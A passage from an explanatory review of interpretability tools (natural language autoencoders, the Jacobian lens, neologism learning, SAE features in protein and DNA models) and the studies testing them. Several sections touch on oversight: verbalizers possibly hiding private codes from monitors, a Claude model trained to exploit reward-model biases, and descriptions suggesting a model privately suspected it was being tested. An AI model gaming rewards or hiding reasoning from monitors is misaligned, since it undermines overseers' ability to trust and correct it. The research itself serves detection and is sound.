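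The loss does not require readable English. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the team added a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start. Training then favors a change in the verbalizer's style only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

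### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

An NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned rabbits at the end of the first line of a couplet about grabbing a carrot, the same point at which Lindsey and colleagues had found "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

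$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}})$$

They then added this difference, at a chosen strength, to the model's activation at the line break. The edit worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse". Other attempts produced muddled endings, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made the model more likely to say it. A second experiment avoided this problem by using a system prompt that rewarded even numbers and a request for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at one system prompt token, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to the same activation. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and the team could not reproduce it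 on the public version of the model.

NLAs have also led researchers to causes they could check independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to and rarely mentioned others. The team suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

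These are selected cases, so they do not show how often a description leads to a real discovery. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using analogies such as king − man + woman. They combined the activations for the three words and had an NLA describe the result. Across four models, the descriptions named the expected fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and hardly ever mentioned the subtracted word. The third word alone might have suggested the answer, but when the team kept only analogies where descriptions of that word never mentioned the target, descriptions of the combined activation still did so 77% to 82% of the time. NLAs never see such combinations in training, so this is good evidence that the descriptions follow directions in activation space, although all the targets were ordinary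 words.

An NLA can describe an idea for which an SAE has no feature. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. SAEs trained on general text had features for individual biases, including this one, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. That idea did appear in NLA descriptions, even though the NLA's training text never mentioned it. The verbalizer started as a copy of this version of Haiku, so its weights already contained the idea.

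### Hidden codes

A description might look like English but carry a private code in its word choices or paragraph order. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. If the reconstructor relied on a code, these changes should have made its reconstructions much worse. They lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE more, but it also removed information.

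*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compares each NLA's own reconstructor with one from another NLA, which could not have learned any private code shared with the verbalizer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor used the verbalizer's descriptions as well as the NLA's own reconstructor did. For Gemma 3 12B, the NLA's own reconstructor did better on some tests, so it and the verbalizer may have developed some conventions of their own.

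### Right theme, wrong details

A description without codes can still contain confabulations, which are fluent but false statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text about a performer called Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but it supplied three different wrong names.

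Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found, more generally, that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that false claims were usually related to the text's subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The team therefore reads descriptions for repeated themes and checks important findings by other means.

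Lek and colleagues measured confabulation in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One language model broke each description into separate claims and checked them against the source text. It also answered questions about the text using only the description:

| Model | Correct answers about the text | Correct continuation, out of ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
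| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can be very informative even if most of its claims are unsupported. For example, if a description gives three wrong names, a reader can still infer that the text is about a name.

The evidence on how training affects confabulation is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the confabulation rate of their NLAs for Claude models stayed roughly constant during training. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and different judges, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

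The reward may be part of the problem. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, always with length 1. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor still has to return a single vector. If it returns "right", the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. If it returned "right" without the description, the errors for the four directions would be 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The verbalizer therefore earns no extra reward for providing this true and useful information.

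Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to denoise. If the noisy copy falls between "right" and "up", a description containing the word "horizontal" is rewarded because it identifies "right" as the original. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, but the share was lower than for ordinary NLAs that the team trained. It fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for a third model, Apertus. The descriptions remained about as useful overall.

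In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims directly, using another language model as the judge. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, mainly because they became vague. A short period of the same supervision at the end of training made the claims considerably more accurate without making them vague, but the descriptions became worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had injected into the model.

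### Facts a model does not report when asked

In a November 2026 study, Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLAs can reveal things that a model fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay spoke, which of three periods between 1700 and 1920 a book passage came from, and which age group a blog's author belonged to. They tried 32 wordings of each question, and with almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the text itself.

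Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a more capable model could use. The result is still encouraging, because the descriptions contained information that Qwen did not use when asked directly. But it does not prove that Qwen had already worked out the answer. A verbalizer is a full language model, so, like a flexible probe, it could use clues in the activation to draw a conclusion that Qwen never drew.

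More training did not always help. Every score rose during the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and at mentioning a plausible method for solving a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Scores for finding secret words and injected concepts kept rising for most of the training, while those for an author's age levelled off. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help reconstruction more, such as quotations from the text, may displace facts useful to a researcher. The version of an NLA with the best reconstruction could therefore be one that no longer mentions what the researcher wants to know.

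### Identifying an activation without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects to using reconstruction to test explanations at all. Suppose a description says that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, replacing the second part with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" might not change the score. The description would still identify the right activation but give a false account of what it does.

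Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial answer. They deleted claims about the source text one at a time and found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026) uses a similar drop in reconstruction to judge individual claims. It defines a faithful claim as one that is true of the activation, regardless of what the model then does with that activation. Šekrst and Geld reply that deleting a false but related claim also hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. We would expect this if words improve reconstruction by pointing to the right region, whether or not they are true.

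Denamganaï proved a more general version of the objection. Let $\sigma$ be any reversible relabelling of descriptions, such as swapping "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer, $AV$, applies the swap and the reconstructor undoes it, then

$$(AR \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ AV) = AR \circ AV$$

The reconstruction is exactly the same, but a person reading the descriptions would now be wrong about every rabbit. Even a perfect reconstruction score can't rule out this kind of error.

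The warm start and the penalty make such a wholesale swap unlikely, and the proof allows accurate reconstruction and true descriptions to go together in practice. But a trained NLA can also reconstruct activations well when its descriptions are untrue. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, who deliberately started an NLA with implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard NLA's.

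Denamganaï also tested whether descriptions help a reader tell a true account of a conversation from a slightly false one. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight versions with one or two details changed, such as a "time-traveling" adventure in place of a "reality-shifting" one. Another language model, the reader, then had to pick the true account using the NLA's description. Scores are scaled so that 0% is how well the reader did with a description of a different conversation and 100% is perfect performance. The score was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. When given the conversation itself, the reader scored between 92% and 100%. Descriptions were much better for telling which of several conversations an account came from.

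### What an intervention can settle

Rival explanations of an activation usually predict different effects from changing it. For example, suppressing an activation should make bad news blunter if the activation reflects a decision to soften it, but should change something else if the activation reflects a guess about the reader's social class. The mouse and penalty experiments were interventions of this kind, and they showed that the edited words corresponded to something that affects the model's output.

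The edits left open what the changed words had captured. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the word "reward" captured a belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain answers, would respond to the same edit in the same way. An edit also tests only the words it changes. The description of the carrot couplet included a line about wearing a white jacket and painting in the summer, and the successful switch to "mouse" is no evidence that this line was accurate.

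The problem is hardest for states that nobody can observe. NLA descriptions sometimes suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. These descriptions became more common when researchers steered the model towards awareness of testing, and tended to become rarer when researchers made the prompts more realistic. Something in the activations clearly tracks these changes, but it could be a state that only records how artificial a prompt looks.

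Interventions on a description also can't reveal what the description leaves out. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then ran them again without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. On a similar task, Bazzani and Mossing had seen no improvement after the first 100 rounds of training and suggested that the activations might hold little of this information. In the two models Denamganaï studied, the activations did contain it.

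### Whose knowledge is it?

A verbalizer can also answer correctly without getting any new information from the activation. Suppose the input mentions the United States and the question is which currency the country uses. A verbalizer that recovers only the words "United States" can supply "dollar" from its own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested two older verbalizers on questions like this. On Llama 3.1 8B, the better one answered 64% correctly, and so did an ordinary copy of the model that was given only the text.

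The team then trained models on facts about invented people. In the strictest version, the answers were invented too, so the verbalizers could not have learned them beforehand. Both verbalizers scored zero until the team trained them on the same invented facts. When the team trained the verbalizer on the facts but not the model under study, the verbalizer still produced them, up to half the time for some questions.

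Newer verbalizers do somewhat better. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test in which the input contained only an invented person's name. Their oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly for open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the answers were familiar things, such as pizza, so the oracles had to find a new connection between known ideas, which is easier than expressing an idea they don't have.

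Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model it will examine can make it less accurate. They trained models to each hint at one of five secret words, then trained an oracle on each model's activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Accuracy fell to 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word, and to 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret word.

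Probes could still read the word inside the oracle, and undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in some middle layers made the word more likely to appear in its answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout the training data and so never helped the oracle choose between answers. A specialist model may have concepts that are active almost all the time, and an oracle trained on that model could miss them for the same reason.

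### A concept that English lacks

All these difficulties would apply at once to a machine-only concept. The NLA's verbalizer might have the concept, since it starts as a copy of the model, but it would still have to express it in English.

When English has no single word for something in an activation, the best outcome would be an accurate paraphrase. Free text can describe many such things, which is its main advantage over a fixed list of labels. But the paraphrase has to fit into a description of under 500 tokens that also covers everything else in the activation, and the reconstructor has to learn to turn the paraphrase back into the right direction.

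The verbalizer could instead drop the concept or replace it with a familiar one. Suppose a model is analysing a chess game, and its activation is 0.9 times a familiar direction plus 0.44 times a new one at right angles to it, for a total length of 1. Suppose also that the direction for "exposed king" has a cosine of 0.8 with the new direction and 0 with the familiar one. With the same baseline error of 0.8 as before, the best possible reconstructions are:

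| What the description conveys | Cosine | Squared error | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The familiar part only | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| The familiar part and "exposed king" | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| The familiar part and an accurate paraphrase | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

An NLA could omit the new concept and still score 0.75, which is within the range of published scores. Adding the wrong concept, "exposed king", would gain most of the remaining reward. The accurate paraphrase would gain only a little more, and the verbalizer may never learn to produce it.

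People often solve this problem by coining a word. The readability penalty makes a verbalizer less likely to do the same, because a new word would be very unlikely under the style it learned in the warm start. Any new word that did appear would also look like a private code, because paraphrasing it would probably destroy its meaning.

Researchers might find more patterns in what the description fails to convey, which they could isolate by subtracting the reconstruction from the original activation. This remainder accounts for 20% to 40% of the variance in the published NLAs. A pattern that recurs across many texts could be a concept that the verbalizer cannot put into words, or a familiar one that the reconstructor reconstructs badly.

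Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words, such as a hidden trigger for unusual behaviour. Other methods might still detect that trigger. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, is a more direct way to study which concepts a model can put into words.

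## Which internal concepts a model can put into words

When a verbalizer describes an activation, some of the description may come from the verbalizer's own knowledge. The Jacobian lens avoids this problem because it needs no second language model. It finds which words an activation makes the model itself more likely to write, next or later in the text.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens to improve on an older tool called the logit lens. After its last layer, a language model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix, $W_U$, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works well near the end of the model but is much less reliable in earlier layers, because they often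 store a concept along a different direction from the one the last layer uses. The Jacobian lens corrects for this difference in direction.

### From small changes to words

Suppose a researcher slightly changes the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at that position and at later ones. For very small changes the effect is linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. Each entry gives the effect of one number in the activation on one number in the final residual stream. The Anthropic team averaged these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

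$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by this average matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

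The norm step rescales the vector, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

The averaging separates what an activation makes the model likely to say in general from its effect in one text. Suppose the same small change to an activation raises the score for "spider" by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 in three texts. It raises the score for "eight" by 0.6 in the first text, which includes a question about legs, but lowers it by 0.4 and 0.2 in the others. The average effect is 0.2 for "spider" and 0 for "eight", so the lens links the change only to "spider".

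*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the method, compares the two lenses on a 34-layer version of Gemma 3, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24, then showed words such as "legs" and "claws".

The lens also gives every token a direction, a row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. Researchers can use these directions to swap one word for another inside the model. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap gives it 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and leaves the rest unchanged. When the Anthropic team made this swap in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a question asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected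 new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "spider" direction might contain a little of "8", so swapping it could change the answer without changing the animal. The team therefore compared this swap with a direct swap of the answers. Swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier in the model, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs.

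Neel Nanda and two colleagues reproduced the main results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he reports that swapping the answer sometimes worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so the simpler explanation may hold for some prompts in that model. A forum post, *J-Lens*, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model.

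### Splitting a concept in two

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so there are many ways to write the same activation as a sum of word directions. As with SAEs, researchers use sparsity to choose between them. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a few word directions without negative weights:

$$h_J = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

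Here $v_i$ is the direction for token $i$, $a_i$ is its strength, and $S$ is a set of at most $k$ tokens. The J-space part of an activation is the sum of this form closest to it, and the remainder is the rest of the activation. The team usually set $k$ to 25 or less, because beyond about 25, adding another token direction typically improved the reconstruction less than adding a random direction did.

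The central experiment applied this split to vectors for whole concepts. To get a vector for soccer, for example, the team asked the model to talk about soccer, recorded the activation just before its answer, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The J-space part, made from 16 word directions, accounted for a median of only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance. Because variance is proportional to the square of length, this part is about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

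The team then asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They swapped the model's choice for another item in the same category, using only one part of the concept vectors at a time:

| What the team swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the model's top five outputs |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
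| The remainder | 5% |

Even the 5% depended on the J-space. The effect fell to zero when the team swapped the remainder but kept the relevant J-space contents at their original values.

The team scaled every change to the same size, so the experiment compares directions, not the two parts at their natural strengths. The result also follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions that affect the model's output.

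A second experiment is harder to explain this way, because it tested reasoning. For 90 questions with an unstated step, the team built a vector for that step by averaging activations from other prompts that implied the same thing, without using the lens. The part of this vector in J-space typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance. Swapping that part produced the answer that fitted the new step in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of trials, or 6% when the team held the J-space contents fixed. The directions that let a model say a word therefore also carry much of its unspoken reasoning, at least on questions like these.

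### Using a property without naming it

A model can use a property without its name entering the J-space. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens's readings of the passage. When they asked which part of speech would come next, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the passage. Similarly, the model correctly continued a story in the past tense without "past" appearing in the readings. The word appeared only when the team asked when the events took place.

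The character count that Claude uses to break lines, which Gurnee and colleagues had found along a curve, was also missing from the J-space during ordinary writing. The team tested this by replacing any number in the forties with the matching number in the sixties, using the word directions. Their example was a passage with lines of about 46 characters:

| Task | Numbers in the lens's readings | Effect of the swap |
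|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | The line broke in the same place |
| Give the length of the line | At 20 positions | The answer changed from 46 to 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | The answer changed from "F" to "S" |

All three tasks required the length, but it appeared in the J-space only for the two questions. The results were similar across 11 passages.

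A word can also be in the J-space without affecting the task. Given a Spanish passage, the model had "Spanish" in its J-space whether it was continuing the text or answering a question about it. When the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" and asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. With the same swap, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

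To find out more generally which abilities depend on the J-space, the team removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Even the heaviest version of this ablation barely affected the model's ability to classify sentiment or find an answer in a given text. But its accuracy on questions that required working out an unstated step fell almost to zero, and it became much worse at translating and summarising. Its performance on maths problems fell less when it could write out its working, perhaps because it then had less to keep track of internally.

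In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, written at Anthropic's invitation, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) cite the adjective and line-length cases as examples of information that a model uses automatically but can make accessible on demand. They also recall an earlier finding that a language model's explanation of how it added numbers had little to do with the method it used. A model may therefore fail to explain its own skill even when the skill relies on something simple.

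### What is in the other 93%?

The figure of 93% for variance outside the J-space comes from vectors for ordinary things that the model can name, such as sports and animals. Much of that variance may therefore be more information about those same things, in a form that the model does not use for speech, rather than concepts that people lack.

An informal experiment by Viswanath supports this reading. When he added only the remainder of a concept vector to a model's activations, the model denied noticing anything. But when a natural language autoencoder was given the activations, it named the concept almost every time. So the model could not report the added concept, even though the concept was a familiar one.

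Parts of speech, tenses and line lengths are familiar too. The Anthropic team also compared the J-space with the features in an SAE's dictionary and found that only a small fraction of the features aligned with it. Most of the others tracked low-level grammar and bookkeeping, such as details of individual tokens. *J-Space* adds that share of variance doesn't measure share of information. One strong signal about punctuation could take up more variance than many subtle ideas.

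The lens can also miss a familiar concept because no single token stands for it. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack on language models, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and someone has to notice that they belong together. In the invited commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors give the example of "sheepdog", which may not be a single token. They add that a model might have different representations for a dog that does something and a dog that has something done to it, and no token marks that difference. They suggest that the J-space only approximates a possible "W-space", whose units would be concepts rather than tokens.

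Nanda and his colleagues found an example in Qwen, whose vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases. Tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared when the model read ambiguous text, such as "the drummer boy marched in line" followed by a line break. The line break suggested that this ordinary sentence might be a line of verse, and "song" or "poem" appeared soon afterwards. Steering against the Chinese tokens seemed to make the model worse at working out what it was reading.

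Nanda calls the finding preliminary, since the steering may simply have disrupted the model. He suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have the same concept but that the lens cannot show it. If so, the lens can fail to show a concept that people can express in four English words.

The ranked lists can also be unreliable. The Anthropic team couldn't make sense of some of them, which could be noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content the team failed to recognise. Nanda expects false positives too, and recommends the lens more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. One reader of his review used a public lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens-based detector scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a classifier that used only the transcript's words, but the gain was too small to pass the test the reader had set in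 advance.

A machine-only concept could therefore lie outside the J-space, or inside it as several words that seem unrelated, so its position would not show that it was new to people. The lens can still help narrow the search, because the model may be unable to describe a feature that affects its answers but lies outside the J-space.

### Teaching a model a new word

When people lack a word for a useful idea, they often invent one, as they did with "doomscrolling". Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues argue in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) that people work hard to develop a shared vocabulary because it helps them understand each other and ask for what they want. If people and a model shared a word for a concept, people could use it to ask the model for that concept, and could also ask the model what the word means.

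The method comes from the position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Researchers add a new token to a model's vocabulary and train only its embedding. This embedding starts as a copy of the embedding for an unrelated word, such as "single".

Each training example adds a request to an ordinary question: "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" stands for the new token. The example also includes a response that shows the concept and an ordinary response that does not. The training objective is

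$$\min_{E_c}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(x, y^{(c)}, y^{(r)}\right)\right]$$

Here $E_c$ is the new embedding, $x$ is the question with its request, $y^{(c)}$ is the response that shows the concept, and $y^{(r)}$ is the ordinary response. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as $y^{(c)}$ becomes more likely, both on its own and relative to $y^{(r)}$. The name "~short" is only for the researchers' convenience, since the model never sees its spelling.

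Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma 3 4B words for seven simple concepts, using 2,100 examples for each. They scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between the model's normal answers and the training examples:

$$\frac{\text{score with the new word} - \text{normal score}}{\text{score of training examples} - \text{normal score}}$$

For instance, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged about two sentences, which closed 98% of the gap. Across the seven concepts, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap.

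The team also tested the method on five concepts from AxBench that were more complex, including references to islands and to payments. For four of them, the new word worked about as well as a written description, or slightly better.

Because the rest of the model is frozen, a new word can only call up behaviour that the model was already capable of, so the method is a plausible way to name a concept the model already has. But, as with a probe, someone first has to collect examples of the concept. The new words also work in only one direction, because Hewitt and colleagues allow them in the model's input but not in its output.

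Training may not be necessary for more capable models. With ten examples in the prompt instead of training, Gemma closed an average of 46% of the gap on five of the concepts, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96%.

### Checking the model's definitions

Gemma could often describe new words that it had learned only from examples of their use. For instance, it wrote that answers matching its new word for wrong answers showed "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalization.

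A model can make up a definition, so the team tested the definitions with plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's definition and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. They tested both one-word synonyms and longer definitions. To write the longer ones, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn the answers into a single instruction.

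| Concept | New word | Longer definition | Best synonym tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer definitions scored nearly as well as the trained words on average, but a definition can score well without being accurate. The definition for wrong answers scored 127%, higher than the trained word. It described replies such as a random word or a string of characters, whereas the training examples came from a request for factually wrong or flawed answers. The definition described a different behavior but still scored well because gibberish also counts as a wrong answer.

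The results are also harder to interpret because Gemini helped write the definitions. The questions contained the new word, so Gemma's replies could display the behaviour as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with the word for frequent use of "like", and that Gemini may have based its definition on how often Gemma used "like" in its replies.

### Words that work on models

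The most surprising definition came from an early version of this test, in which the team asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers. Gemma's output included the synonym "lack" and a made-up claim that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without".

When the team added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asking for a "record" answer left the average at 42.8, so odd wording alone does not explain the drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash had never been trained on the new word, but its median answer also fell, from 37 sentences to 4.

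Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they consistently affect models but seem unrelated to the concept when people read them. Another example is "unrivaled", which closed 25% of the gap for flattery. Gemma also gave "detailed" as a synonym for its long-answer word, which looks sensible, but asking for a detailed answer made its answers slightly shorter.

A machine-only synonym can refer to a concept that people already have. People understand short answers, and only the link between "lack" and brevity is strange. The researchers themselves judged that link to be strange, and a person asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that something should be left out.

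The team also trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than it did to a reference answer, a concept that is harder for people to recognise. Gemma succeeded on this concept 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt. The team trained two more words, one for short answers and one for answers containing more numbers. When they asked for all three properties at once, the combined score was 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples. For short answers alone, the examples worked better.

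A model can learn to use a word that people would struggle to apply, since a reader could not easily tell which of two answers Gemini would rate as more probable. But the researchers defined this concept themselves and could calculate the right answer. To name an unfamiliar feature from a dictionary, they would have to train the word on texts that activate the feature, then check the definition against the feature's activity on new texts. They would also have to test the definition on people, because "lack" passed the plug-in test even though no one could learn from it what the new word meant.

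Both the Jacobian lens and neologism learning require a model that uses human language. A model trained only on protein sequences has tokens for amino acids, so the lens would return a list of amino acids, and nobody could ask the model for a definition. Researchers have to compare the features of such models with scientific data instead.

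## Case studies from models trained on scientific data

Language models learn from text that already uses human concepts, so unsurprisingly most of their features look familiar. A model trained on proteins or DNA learns from the molecules instead, so it could pick up regularities that biologists have missed without being limited by their vocabulary. Biologists can also check a candidate feature against data that don't depend on the model, such as a protein's metal-binding site or a patient's diagnosis. People still have some influence on what the model learns, because they choose which molecules to sequence and supply labels when they train it for a particular task.

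A feature in such a model may match something biologists already know, which makes it a *rediscovery*, or suggest a *hypothesis* they have not yet established. If independent measurements support the hypothesis, it becomes a *confirmed finding*. Most results so far are rediscoveries.

### Known biology in protein models

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict the amino acids in a chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on one such model, ESM-2. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that correlated strongly with up to 143 known concepts, such as binding sites. The comparison could only find concepts biologists already knew, because it started from a list of them. The matches still show that a model can learn something like the concept of a binding site from sequences alone.

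Other searches gave similar results. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) found both general features and features specific to one family of related proteins. Gujral, Bafna and colleagues also trained SAEs on protein models in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (2025). According to MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, their features most often tracked protein families and certain functions, including metabolic processes. Gujral expected people to learn new biology "at some point" by looking inside much more powerful models.

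Matching features to a database can also hide a discovery. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how proteins fold. The study compared the model's SAE features with annotations of 100,000 proteins in the Swiss-Prot database, using 562 concepts for individual amino acids and 8,714 for whole proteins. Most of the labeled features detect a protein family or a domain (a section that recurs in many proteins), and they respond to only a few amino acids in each member. The comparison counts a missing annotation as a "no", even if nobody has checked for that property.

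Suppose a feature is active on 100 proteins, and the database records a zinc-binding site in 80 of them. The label "zinc-binding site" then agrees with the database 80% of the time. If 15 of the other 20 proteins also bind zinc, the label is right 95% of the time, and the feature has picked out 15 unrecorded sites. A laboratory could test the hypothesis that each of the 20 proteins binds zinc. The confirmed sites would be real findings, although zinc binding is an old concept.

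*RumiFold* reports no such laboratory test. The team also did not ablate or strengthen any SAE feature, so the labels do not show which features the model uses.

An automatic labeller that describes every feature will give familiar names to unfamiliar ones. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features from ESMC, a protein model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-5 wrote a biological description for every feature, including 3,096 structural motifs and 2,984 binding sites. This complete coverage is suspicious because experts judged nearly half of the Gemma 2 9B dictionary incoherent, though protein features may be more coherent.

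The Latent Space newsletter's discussion of ESMC and its developer, Biohub, describes searching such dictionaries for features that predict unknown biology. It also mentions laboratory tests of molecules designed with Biohub's models. A successful design is evidence that the models are good at design, but it doesn't show what any particular feature means.

### The tree of life in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. The interpretability company Goodfire worked with the institute to break the model's activations into features, and the results appeared in *Nature*. Goodfire's *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, a page advertising its services, says the features cover sequence, structure and function. The team also found a curved surface in the model's activation space that represents the tree of life, the branching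 history that relates all species.
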